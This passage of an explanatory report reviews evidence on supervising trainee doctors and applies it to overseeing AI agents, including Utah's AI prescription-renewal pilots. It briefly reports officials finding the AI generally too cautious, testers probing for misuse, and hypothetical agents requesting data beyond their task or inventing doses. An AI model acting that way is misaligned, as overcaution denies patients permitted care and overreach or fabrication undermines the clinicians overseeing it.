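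The level that students needed to complete their placement also influenced the ratings. Students mentioned it to their teachers, and one teacher who found the scale confusing gave that level to anyone who seemed good enough. Twelve interviews soon after a change can't show how common these habits are, and more training might reduce them. But they show that the identical scores a committee receives can represent quite different judgements. Postmes and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found prospective ratings less reliable than retrospective ones.

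### What supervisors weigh besides ability

A supervisor who leaves the room depends on the resident to report accurately and call for help in time, and ability alone does not guarantee either. In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, ten Cate and Chen (2020) analysed ten studies, reported in 13 publications, to find out what else supervisors look for. Most of the studies relied on interviews. Ability to do the specific task was the main condition for trust, but four other qualities recurred.

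Integrity includes telling the truth and putting the patient's interests first. For example, a resident who forgot to check a blood result tells the attending so instead of guessing the value. Reliability means doing consistently careful work and keeping promises. Humility means knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from mistakes. One clinician in the studies trusted a resident because the resident asked for help when unsure. A very able resident who never calls for help may therefore be a greater risk at night than a less able one who calls early.

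Ten Cate and his co-author call the last quality agency, meaning taking the initiative. Supervisors had more trust in residents who anticipated problems, volunteered information and asked for supervision before a situation became urgent. Agency overlaps with the other qualities. For example, a resident who reports an omission without being asked also shows integrity.

These findings describe what supervisors value, which is not necessarily what makes patients safer. Ten Cate and Chen chose the studies they considered most important to the field, and ten Cate had worked on some of them. Supervisors also relied on indirect signs, such as a resident's reputation, seniority or confidence, any of which could mislead them. Ten Cate and Chen warn against turning the qualities into a checklist, because assessors who don't understand the ideas behind it may misuse it. They prefer that assessors make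 an overall judgement with all five qualities in mind.

The task and the setting also influence the decision. Santen, Wolff and colleagues (2018), in *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, held two discussion groups with attendings and two with residents at one American training programme. Attendings gave residents less freedom when a patient was very ill, when a procedure was risky or when a family seemed likely to complain. They felt able to step back when an experienced nurse was in the room, because the nurse would fetch them if the resident made a mistake.

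A busy shift could increase or reduce a resident's freedom. One attending gave more freedom to residents they already trusted, but gave the others exact orders because there was no time to let them work the problem out. The attending's temperament mattered too. Residents described some attendings who hovered over everyone and others who were "ghosts". One attending said their last missed diagnosis probably played a huge role in how much freedom they allowed.

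Santen and colleagues conclude that the influence of every other factor depends on the attending's own approach, so the same resident may have different amounts of freedom under different attendings. Four discussion groups can't measure the size of this effect, but they give a good reason not to base a lasting permission on one supervisor's opinion, since that supervisor may be unusually cautious or trusting.

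### Supervision and judgements of competence on the ward

If attendings supervised weak residents closely and left strong ones alone, a hospital could infer competence from the amount of help each resident received. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* (Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich, 2021) examined the link between supervision and competence on the internal medicine wards of three Canadian hospitals. It covered ten pairs of doctors, each an attending and a senior resident working together for two weeks. Observers followed each pair for up to seven hours a day on two days about a week apart, and interviewed both doctors separately after each day. They interviewed the attending once more at the end.

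The researchers deliberately recruited attendings who had a reputation for adjusting their supervision to the resident, so a link between supervision and competence should have been relatively easy to see. They identified 37 incidents and eight kinds of supervisory behaviour:

- treating the patient directly
- going to the bedside with the resident
- dealing with hospital bureaucracy
- taking over the lead in a discussion
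- changing the resident's treatment plan
- answering questions and helping with decisions
- teaching the resident something for future cases
- checking the resident's work, often without the resident's knowledge

None of these behaviours reliably showed what the attending thought of the resident. Attendings went to the bedside when a resident needed support, but also when a patient was dying or they wanted to talk to the nurses. They checked up on residents whether or not those residents had impressed them.

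In one pair, the attending stepped in five times: taking over a team discussion, dealing with a question about a patient's fitness to drive, offering to treat other patients during the resident's teaching session, treating someone with a life-threatening condition and helping with a rare case. The attending described the resident as "a very strong clinician" and gave reasons for helping other than the resident's ability, such as the limited services available over the coming weekend.

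In another pair, by contrast, a resident working alone overnight delayed important care, and the attending's opinion of that resident fell. The attending told the interviewer that they hadn't changed how they supervised the resident, and the observers saw no change either. In a third pair, an attending thought slightly better of a resident who asked for help with laboratory results. The resident couldn't name the disease but had recognised that the pattern was abnormal and needed attention.

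Supervisors can also step back too soon. The attending in that third pair was impressed by how the resident ran team meetings, began to arrive late and eventually stopped coming. A couple of days later, the attending found that some things could have gone better. In this case, the attending did adjust supervision to the resident's perceived competence, but had partly misjudged it.

Gilchrist and colleagues argue that a retrospective scale would probably have misrepresented the attendings' opinions of these residents. It would have made the strong clinician look weak, because the attending had helped so often. They recommend recording both what the supervisor did and why. The same problem would arise if the shop counted how often a senior engineer took over a colleague's approval requests. A high count might mean the colleague was struggling, or only that a big sale was about to start.

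The study was small, its volunteers were probably more competent than average, and the observers saw only two days of each two-week period. Attendings may tie supervision more closely to competence when a resident is clearly unsafe. But even a few clear cases of heavy supervision for a strong resident show that a hospital can't infer competence from the amount of help alone.

### What holds back the highest levels

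Committees have their own difficulties, which become visible when a country records all their decisions in one place. In 2025, Taiwan's society of ear, nose and throat surgeons required all 35 of its training programmes to enter their committees' decisions into a shared online platform. Jeng-Wen Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform*, analysed 3,504 decisions, one for each of 292 residents in each of 12 EPAs, and compared each decision with a national target for the resident's year of training.

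Residents met the target in 73 per cent of the decisions. The median level was 2 in the first year, 3 in the second and third, and 4 in the fourth and fifth. The target for the fifth and final year was 5 for 11 of the 12 activities, and final-year residents accounted for 42 per cent of missed targets. Experts had set the targets by consensus and nobody had tested them against how well residents later performed, so a missed target does not in itself mean that a resident was unsafe.

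Jeng-Wen Chen and colleagues report that the odds of meeting a target were 59 per cent lower, after adjustment for other factors, in programmes whose committees submitted decisions once a year instead of twice. The odds were 25 per cent lower for three complex activities that residents normally master late, such as facial plastic surgery. More frequent reviews might help committees see whether a resident's work is consistently good and tell the resident what evidence is missing.

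But neither feature was clearly linked to results in the final year, when the gap at the top appeared, so more reviews may do little to close it. Final-year results differed more by type of hospital, number of attendings and region, and the data aren't enough to establish why. The analysis also treated the 12 decisions about each resident as independent. Since a strong resident is likely to do well in several activities, the estimates are probably less certain than they look.

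Jeng-Wen Chen and colleagues suggest four reasons for the gap. Committees may demand more evidence before they grant the highest level. Senior residents treat more complex patients, so attendings stay involved even when the resident is highly competent. Some difficult activities come so late in training that residents have little time to build a record. Senior residents often guide junior colleagues informally, and nobody records this guidance as evidence.

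The study did not test any of these explanations. The first three could limit permission to work unsupervised as much as permission to supervise. The discussion of the results sometimes blurs the two by describing level 5 as unsupervised practice. Only the last explanation is specific to supervision. If it is right, some residents may already supervise well but have no way to prove it, because their files describe how they treat patients but contain little about how they guide other doctors. Attendings could supply that evidence by watching senior residents supervise and keeping those observations separate from records of the residents' own clinical work.

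## What closer supervision does to errors and patient outcomes

Entrustment scales are based on the assumption that closer supervision makes a trainee's work safer, but researchers have found this hard to confirm. A randomised trial found no clear benefit on medical wards, and two analyses of the same surgical records reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Much of the difficulty is that attendings choose which cases to leave to residents and tend to leave the safer ones.

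### A randomised trial on medical wards

Kathleen Finn and colleagues ran the trial on the general medical wards of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and published it in 2018. Twenty-two attendings each worked two weeks under standard supervision and two weeks under increased supervision, in random order, so neither arrangement had better attendings than the other.

*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019), a summary on PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, describes both arrangements. In each, attendings saw newly admitted patients with the residents. Under standard supervision, the residents then did the morning round of the other patients alone and discussed them with the attending later in the day, whereas under increased supervision the attending joined that round too.

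The trial counted both preventable harm and near misses as errors. According to its registry entry, which Syfrah (2017) reproduces, five research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs for possible errors and asked the ward nurses about others. Four doctors then classified each incident without knowing who the attending was or which arrangement applied, so their views on supervision could not influence how they classified it.

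*See One, Do One, Call Me Later* (Frank), a review for medical educators, gives the results. Among 1,259 patients, who spent a total of 5,772 days in hospital, residents and attendings made 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under increased supervision. This 15 per cent fall was not statistically significant (P = .21). Errors that harmed patients fell from 80 to 70.9 per 1,000 patient-days, which was not significant either, and nearly all of these errors did little harm. Hospital stays were about the same length under both arrangements, and patients were about as likely to need intensive care.

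Increased supervision also had drawbacks. A review by Joule, a service for Canadian Medical Association members, reports that interns, the most junior residents, spoke for 55 minutes of the round when the attending was there and 64 minutes when the attending was not, although the round took the same time. Residents felt less autonomous and less efficient. Attendings thought that patients received better care, but they knew which arrangement they were in, so their opinion is weaker evidence than the count of errors.

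### Why the trial does not show that supervision is useless

A P value of .21 means that if joining the round made no difference to errors, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one trial in five. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. The gap could therefore be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that it was.

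The confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Joule reports that the error rate under increased supervision was 0.85 times the rate under standard supervision, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.64 to 1.09. The effect of increased supervision might therefore be anywhere from a 36 per cent cut in errors to a 9 per cent rise. The rate under standard supervision was 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days, so this range runs from 39 fewer errors per 1,000 patient-days to 10 more.

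The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. Frank notes that Finn and colleagues chose its size to detect a difference of 40 per cent, a figure they took from a study of how children's doctors hand over patients between shifts. The width of the interval implies that if increased supervision really cut errors by 15 per cent, a trial of this size would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time. To detect that effect four times out of five, it would have needed more than five times as much data.

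A fall of 15 per cent could still be worth having. On a ward with 20 patients, it would prevent about one error every three days. Most of the errors did little harm, so the reduction may not justify the attending's time, and we can't tell from the trial whether it does.

Finn and Iyasere, two of the researchers, also pointed out in an interview, *Is More Supervision of Medical Residents Always Better for Patient Care?* (2018), that even under standard supervision, attendings saw every patient daily, reviewed test results, and discussed the residents' plans. The trial therefore compared close supervision with slightly less close supervision. Under the latter, a resident's mistake on the morning round might last until the afternoon, when the attending could correct it.

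The hospital was not typical either. Frank mentions that the attendings were among the hospital's most highly rated teachers and that the trial avoided the summer, when new interns arrive. Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor who reviewed the trial, adds that the training programme emphasises residents' autonomy. Its residents may have been unusually good at working alone. The trial makes it unlikely that having attendings join the morning round would halve errors at a hospital like this one, but it provides little evidence about new interns whose work nobody checks.

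### How surgeons decide when to step back

Surgical records provide far larger samples. For each operation, some hospitals record whether the attending surgeon scrubbed in, which means washing and putting on sterile clothing to operate. An attending who has not scrubbed in can watch and advise but can't take over immediately.

However, attendings choose when to scrub in, and they have good reasons, so their presence is not random. In *Is the operative autonomy granted to a resident consistent with operative performance* (2018), 429 surgeons at 14 training programmes completed 8,798 assessments, rating a resident's performance in an operation and recording how much autonomy they had allowed. Residents had the most autonomy in easy and common operations. They were also 20 times more likely to have had meaningful autonomy when their performance was good enough for independent practice than when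 it was not.

In 13.8 per cent of the assessments, the surgeons gave meaningful autonomy to a resident who did not perform well enough for independent practice. The true figure may be higher, since the same surgeon rated both the autonomy and the performance and might have been reluctant to admit trusting the wrong person.

If surgeons leave easy operations to good residents, those operations will usually go well whether or not the decision was wise. The online shop could misread its records in the same way. Suppose a junior engineer approves changes of wording and a senior engineer approves changes to the payment code. The senior engineer's approvals will probably lead to more outages because payment code is riskier to change, so the higher count wouldn't show that the junior engineer should approve those changes instead.

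### Two answers from one surgical database

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, keeps detailed records of a large sample of their surgical operations and follows the patients for 30 days. According to *Why Not This Case?*, a study of these records, a nurse notes the level of supervision at the time of surgery, so the patient's later outcome can't influence what the nurse writes.

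Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, studied 862,425 operations from 2004 to 2019 in which a resident was the main surgeon. The operations in which the attending scrubbed in scored about 40 per cent higher for complexity and included a much larger share of chest surgery. In those operations, 1.5 per cent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 1.2 per cent when the attending did not scrub in, but given the differences between the operations, the higher death rate doesn't show that supervision is harmful.

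Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, dealt with this problem by matching. For 137,749 of the 138,750 operations that residents had done without a scrubbed attending, they found a similar operation that a resident had done with one. They matched the operations on the type and year of the procedure, whether it was an emergency, and the patient's age, sex, race and state of health.

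Deaths and complications did not differ significantly between the matched groups. The odds ratio for death, which would be 1 if the odds were equal, was 1.03, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.11. Unlike the ward trial, this analysis was large enough to show that even a moderate difference is unlikely, provided the matched operations were comparable. Oliver and colleagues concluded that efforts to give residents more autonomy are "both safe and needed".

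Kashner and colleagues instead fitted a regression to all the operations to estimate how the risk of death varied with each recorded factor while holding the others constant. The factors included whether the attending scrubbed in, the patient's health, the complexity of the operation, the resident's year of training and several features of the hospital. After this adjustment, supervision looked protective, with 14.2 per cent fewer deaths when the attending scrubbed in (interval 0.3 to 29.9 per cent). Kashner and colleagues also found fewer complications and readmissions.

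Of every 1,000 patients, 14.54 died when attendings scrubbed in, and Kashner and colleagues estimate that 2.03 more would have died if those attendings had not. The 14.2 per cent figure is therefore the rise in the odds of death without a scrubbed attending, which corresponds to about 12 per cent fewer deaths with one. The interval for the extra deaths runs from 0.04 to 4.26 per 1,000, so the true number could be close to zero.

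### Why both results can be right

Oliver and colleagues asked what would have happened if attendings had joined the operations they left to residents, whereas Kashner and colleagues asked how the operations attendings did join would have gone without them.

The benefit of an attending scrubbing in is how much it lowers the patient's risk of death. Matching averages this benefit over the operations that attendings did not join, but Kashner and colleagues wanted the average over the operations that attendings did join. The two averages are equal if scrubbing in helps every patient by the same amount, but they can differ widely if it helps mainly in difficult operations.

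Suppose a group of hospitals does 10,000 operations. In simple operations, 1 per cent of patients die whether or not the attending surgeon scrubs in. In complex ones, 2 per cent die if the attending scrubs in and 3 per cent if not. Attendings leave 1,000 operations, nearly all simple, to residents and scrub in for the other 9,000.

| | Operations that attendings left | Operations that attendings joined |
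|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 operations, 9 deaths (1%) | 3,000 operations, 30 deaths (1%) |
| Complex | 100 operations, 3 deaths (3%) | 6,000 operations, 120 deaths (2%) |
| Total | 1,000 operations, 12 deaths (1.2%) | 9,000 operations, 150 deaths (1.7%) |

The totals suggest that patients are safer without the attending, although scrubbing in never hurts anyone in this example.

Suppose attendings had joined the 1,000 operations they left. The 900 simple operations would still have led to 9 deaths, but the 100 complex ones would have led to 2 instead of 3, for a total of 11 deaths instead of 12. A matched study would be very unlikely to detect a difference that small, and its conclusion would be that supervision made no difference.

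If attendings had instead been absent from the 9,000 operations they joined, the simple operations would still have led to 30 deaths, but the complex ones would have led to 180 instead of 120, an increase of 60. Attendings in this example are already present where they are most useful, so adding more supervision would help little and removing it would do a lot of harm.

The example also shows why the damage is hard to estimate. The figure of 60 extra deaths depends on how often patients die in complex operations without a scrubbed attending, and the only evidence for that is 3 deaths in 100 operations. One fewer death among those 100 would have reduced the estimate to zero, and one more would have doubled it.

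### What each method assumes

Matching works only if nothing outside the records affected both the attending's choice and the patient's risk. That is doubtful, because attendings know things about a case that aren't in the database. Oliver and colleagues matched the patients and procedures but not the residents. If attendings mainly let their best residents operate without them, the study compared excellent residents working alone with average residents who had help. Both groups of patients might then do equally well, even though the excellent residents' patients would have done better with an attending at the table.

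In the study by Oliver and colleagues, matching also excluded about 84 per cent of the 871,546 operations that residents had done with a scrubbed attending. The result therefore does not cover the operations that attendings were least willing to leave to residents, though this is not a fault in a study of the operations they did leave.

Kashner and colleagues could not match in the other direction, pairing each operation that had a scrubbed attending with one that did not, because there were too few without. Their regression instead depends on the assumptions that the patterns found across all the operations also hold where operations without a scrubbed attending are scarce, and that no important factor is missing. The researchers tested for missing factors and found no sign of any, but they acknowledge that such tests can reveal a bias and cannot prove that none exists.

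Factors left out of the regression could have distorted the estimate in either direction. If attendings scrubbed in for patients who looked frailer than their records suggested, the regression would underestimate the benefit. It would overestimate the benefit if the operations without a scrubbed-in attending were mostly on days when the whole department was overstretched, since patients might do worse on those days anyway.

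The results for urology suggest that some distortion remains. Scrubbing in appeared to help most in chest, vascular and orthopaedic surgery, but in urology the odds of death were 26 per cent higher when the attending scrubbed in. Scrubbing in itself seems unlikely to have raised the odds. A more likely explanation is that urologists scrub in for patients who are sicker in ways the database does not record, though the result could also be chance. Kashner and colleagues say the differences between specialties need more research.

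A small benefit that is the same in every operation would also fit both studies, because their intervals overlap. From Kashner and colleagues' description, their main regression seems to estimate one effect for all the operations, which they then apply to the ones attendings joined. The data therefore don't prove that attendings make more difference in the operations they join, although it would be odd if they didn't. Kashner and colleagues also mention another team that got both results from a narrower set of common operations. The team found no difference when it compared matched pairs, but its regression linked the absence of a scrubbed attending to more complications.

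In 91 per cent of the operations without a scrubbed attending, the attending was still in the operating room, and in the rest they were available nearby. Neither study can show what happens when a resident has nobody to call.

A hospital that wants to give residents slightly more independence needs to know how supervision affects borderline cases, where one attending would scrub in and another would not. Kashner and colleagues' average probably overstates the danger, because it includes the hardest operations, which the hospital would not leave to residents. The hospital could not rely on Oliver and colleagues' result either, because the extra operations left to residents would be ones that attendings currently choose to join. A randomised trial limited to borderline cases would be more useful than either analysis, and probably easier to justify to patients than a trial that included every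 operation.

### Studies from 2026 of residents operating alone

*Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about residents who operate with no attending in the room. The study followed 24,523 patients at 77 British hospitals for four months. Residents performed 8,309 of the operations with a consultant (the British equivalent of an attending) in the operating theatre and 3,056 without one.

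After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was almost the same in both groups. But the patients of unsupervised residents were 39 per cent less likely to need another operation, 45 per cent less likely to have a heart attack and 58 per cent less likely to develop a sudden kidney injury.

Goh and colleagues think that consultants probably left residents alone with suitable patients, which would explain why these figures seem to show that having a consultant in the room more than doubles the risk of kidney injury. The records support this explanation. A smaller share of unsupervised residents' patients had severe, life-threatening illness (11 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for supervised residents) and a smaller share had kidney failure before the operation (6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent). The researchers adjusted for known risks like these, but a consultant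 who sees a patient and decides to stay may notice others.

Gaps in the records could also have affected the comparison. The type of operation was missing for 14 per cent of the supervised operations but only 0.2 per cent of the unsupervised ones, and the main analysis used only patients with complete data. Goh and colleagues still say that their results support the safety of the current British training system. That may be true of the system as a whole, in which consultants choose the cases, but it would not be true if residents were left alone with whichever patients arrived. They also warn against leaving all residents unsupervised.

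*Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a heart surgery study from Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, matched 803 operations that senior residents had completed without a consultant scrubbed in with 803 that consultants had led. Six of the residents' patients died in hospital, compared with 12 of the consultants'. Survival over the following years was similar in the two groups.

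But residents had begun 917 operations on their own. In 114 of these, or about one in eight, a consultant scrubbed in partway through because of complications or to help the operation along. Kumar and colleagues left these cases out, which could make the residents' results look better by removing operations that had run into trouble. The study doesn't report how many of the 114 patients died. If six had, the death rate for operations that residents began alone would have been 1.3 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent, and most of the residents' apparent advantage would have disappeared. Grouping operations by how they began would have avoided this problem.

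Matching also failed to make the two groups' operations equally difficult. Consultants still did three times as many operations on several heart valves at once, while residents did more of the simpler bypass operations. The numbers were small, and the odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.50, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.33. That interval includes a rise of a third in the odds of death, which would mean about five extra deaths per 1,000 operations at the consultants' rate. The result therefore doesn't exclude a clinically significant difference, although Kumar and colleagues say it does.

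In the 114 cases, consultants noticed or heard that an operation was going badly and stepped in. The good results in the other 803 depended on consultants being able to do this, and on careful preparation. Residents usually operated alone only in the last months of their training, after at least six years of heart surgery and more than 150 supervised operations as the main surgeon.

Operating "independently" often still involves a good deal of checking. *Resident autonomy in orthopedic trauma*, a matched study of broken thigh bones, found that senior residents who operated alone had results comparable to those of specialists. Before they could operate alone, the residents had to pass exams and perform consistently well under observation. An attending also reviewed every case and plan before the operation and stayed on call during it, and the department discussed the resident's performance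 afterwards. The study therefore shows how well residents operate when an attending has already approved the plan.

### When supervision fails

Legal claims provide more direct evidence of harm from poor supervision. In *Medical Errors Involving Trainees*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2007) studied claims against doctors covered by five American insurers. Specialist doctors read the files and found 889 cases in which an error injured a patient. Trainees played an important part in 240 of these, and a third of those 240 patients died.

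The reviewers judged that a lack of supervision had contributed to 54 per cent of the trainees' errors, compared with 7 per cent of the other errors. An attending alone had failed to supervise in 82 per cent of the cases with poor supervision, and both an attending and a senior resident had failed in another 12 per cent.

Part of the gap between 54 and 7 per cent arises because fully trained doctors usually have no supervisor who could fail. Nor is the 54 per cent a measure of how dangerous poor supervision is, since we would also need to know how often trainees work without adequate supervision when nothing goes wrong. If half of all trainees' work lacked adequate supervision, we would expect about half of their errors to lack it too, even if supervision made no difference.

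The reviewers also knew that each patient had been injured, which may have made them more likely to blame poor supervision. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this hindsight bias and note that serious injuries are more likely than minor ones to lead to a claim. The errors happened between 1979 and 2001, and hospitals have changed since then. But CRICO's *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* (2020) reports that newer claims against trainees often involved procedures with inadequate supervision.

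The claims do show how supervision fails. Trainees' errors had nearly four contributing causes on average, so a missing supervisor was seldom the only cause. In 58 per cent of the cases, the trainee lacked the necessary skill or knowledge, most often when making a diagnosis. One surgical resident missed a bile leak after an abdominal operation, and an obstetric resident failed to recognise that a baby was lying bottom first. Residents who make such mistakes may not know they need help, so a supervisor who waits for a call may never get one.

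Studies of ordinary care provide weak evidence in the same direction. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (Van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) covers 97 studies, 43 of which compared residents' results with those of fully trained doctors. In 34 of the 43, residents' patients did no worse, usually when the residents had proper supervision and extra time to operate. Two studies found worse outcomes for the patients of unsupervised residents. In three others, the fully trained doctors' patients did worse, probably because those doctors had treated the more difficult cases. Many of the studies were small, and most only observed existing hospital practice, so the choice of cases could also have affected their results.

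This evidence gives good reason to think that supervision prevents some serious harm, especially in difficult cases and when the trainee does not recognise the problem. The evidence that closer supervision of a capable trainee helps in routine cases is much weaker. There is also little evidence on how good the supervisor has to be. Kashner and colleagues had no data on the attendings' clinical or supervisory skills, so their analysis counts supervision by an excellent attending the same as supervision by a careless one. Singh and colleagues linked about one in eight of the supervision failures to senior residents who were overseeing junior ones, and found no widely available, clear guidelines for that kind of supervision.

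## How far an AI agent resembles a trainee doctor

Medical supervision can serve as a model for overseeing AI in two ways. An organisation can treat the AI as the trainee and ask what it may do and how closely a person should watch it. It can also treat the human overseer as the trainee, who has to earn trust to approve the AI's actions. At the online shop, a manager might let the agent restart services without approval once it has handled 100 restarts well. The manager might also let an engineer approve restarts alone after judging 100 proposed restarts well. The shop may need both rules, because while the agent still needs approval, its safety depends partly on who approves its actions.

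### Entrusting and licensing the AI

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an entrustment scale for AI tools used in training health professionals, not in treating patients. Its co-authors include Olle ten Cate, who introduced EPAs. Gin and colleagues think entrustment can help educators identify and reduce the risks of generative AI tools, which offer limited transparency.

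The same idea could work for the shop's agent. At the lowest level, the agent would only suggest a correction, and an engineer would write it. At the next, the agent would write the correction and deploy it only after approval. At higher levels, the agent would deploy corrections itself, first with an engineer on call and then with only a review afterwards. As with a resident, the agent's level could vary by task, such as high for restarts and low for payment code.

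Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel go further and propose a licence for AI that treats patients with little or no supervision. They published the proposal in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, and Bergman explains it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI would have to go through four stages to work there.

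1. It takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams, and scores at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a resident does, and human clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that clinic. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
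4. It has to renew the licence every one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would certify the AI, and the states would have to accept its decisions. Bergman argues that AI that only helps existing doctors can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them, so some AI has to work on its own. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a similar 2025 proposal by Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the same university, and colleagues. The proposal includes national exams for AI and a "residency" in accredited centres.

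The supervised period is probably more informative than the exams. A person who passes a medical exam almost certainly has abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question, but an AI with the same score may lack some of them. Exams also can't show how an AI will perform in a particular clinic. Bergman mentions the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, as a lesson that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients.

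### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced the first US pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the developer, Doctronic, as long as the company keeps to a contract. Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this amounted to "giving something that is not human a medical license".

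The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the AI renews a prescription. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the old prescription or the pill bottle. The AI looks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI can issue one for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also request a doctor's review.

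Doctors check the AI less closely as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Supervision of a resident relaxes in a similar order, but only after a hospital committee decides that the resident's work is good enough. The agreement defines Doctronic's phases by the number of patients. It lists several performance measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but its description of the phases gives no score that the AI must reach.

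A later pilot, in which an AI from Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines, does set required scores. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 and 9 disagreements respectively. So far, these standards differ from those of the Doctronic pilot, which is also in Utah. In a critique of the Doctronic pilot, Penn LDI argues that licensed AI would need common standards of readiness, as doctors have.

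Doctronic might not have met Legion's standard. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Without the review, about six or seven of every 100 cases would have led to a renewal that a doctor disagreed with. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

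A disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, though. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical licensing board, state officials report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, Legion's threshold of 98 per cent may require more agreement than two doctors usually reach, although the rate could differ for psychiatric drugs. The officials also describe the AI as generally too cautious, and they removed one drug from the pilot.

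About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

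These results don't rule out rare, serious errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals on average, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250 renewals and a 29 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 1,250.

Like the rejection rate in Kang's scheme, the agreement rate looks good when reviewers approve everything without reading it. Doctronic's reviewers evidently did not do this, since they disagreed with 9 per cent of the recommended renewals. But the review plan only requires them to hold a Utah licence and doesn't test whether they notice a bad renewal. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help if it also examines the reviewers.

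Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused and considered the system safe, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, a law firm that follows the dispute. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every refill before it went out, but this will no longer be true when the second phase begins.

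Utah's programme had grown to include pilots with four companies by October 2026, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns that people often agree to one use of AI in healthcare and soon end up with far more than they planned.

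### Training people to supervise AI

Other proposals concern the people who work with AI. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) addresses attendings whose residents use AI. The attending may never see the AI's output, so they have to find out how the resident used the AI. The paper offers a structured conversation for doing this, called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation).

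Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a presentation for medical teachers, explains the steps an attending can take when a resident has used AI, for example to ask about a patient's chest pain. The attending first asks what the resident thought and what they typed into the AI, to separate the resident's reasoning from the AI's. The attending then asks for evidence for and against the diagnosis, and whether the resident read the sources the AI cited. Next, the resident considers where their view differed from the AI's and which was right. The attending uses the answers to teach both medicine and the use of AI, then advises the resident on how to use AI safely.

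A senior engineer at the shop could question an overseer in the same way after an approval. This would help show whether the overseer understood the change or just trusted the summary. But it takes time, and it works only if the senior engineer can tell who was right.

DEFT-AI is based on earlier research, but its value in practice is uncertain. Medical Brief describes the paper as a synthesis of more than 70 publications, from which Abdulnour and colleagues developed new frameworks. A synthesis can show that a method is plausible, but a trial would be needed to find out whether residents catch more of an AI's mistakes after such conversations.

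Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agents to Governance*, divide the skills that clinicians need into three tiers. Everyone who uses AI needs the first tier: giving clear instructions, supervising agents, checking output, protecting privacy and telling patients about the AI. A smaller group of experienced users would learn to evaluate a whole system, for instance by judging whether it misses too many cases of a disease or works worse for some groups of patients. Clinical leaders would learn to set policy, assign responsibility and manage changes to the model.

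The framework describes behaviour that an examiner could observe. In the first tier, for example, a clinician should notice and block an agent that asks for a patient's social history when it only has to refill a prescription. The clinician should also catch an invented dose in a draft by checking it against the patient's records and trusted guidelines. An employer could test either skill.

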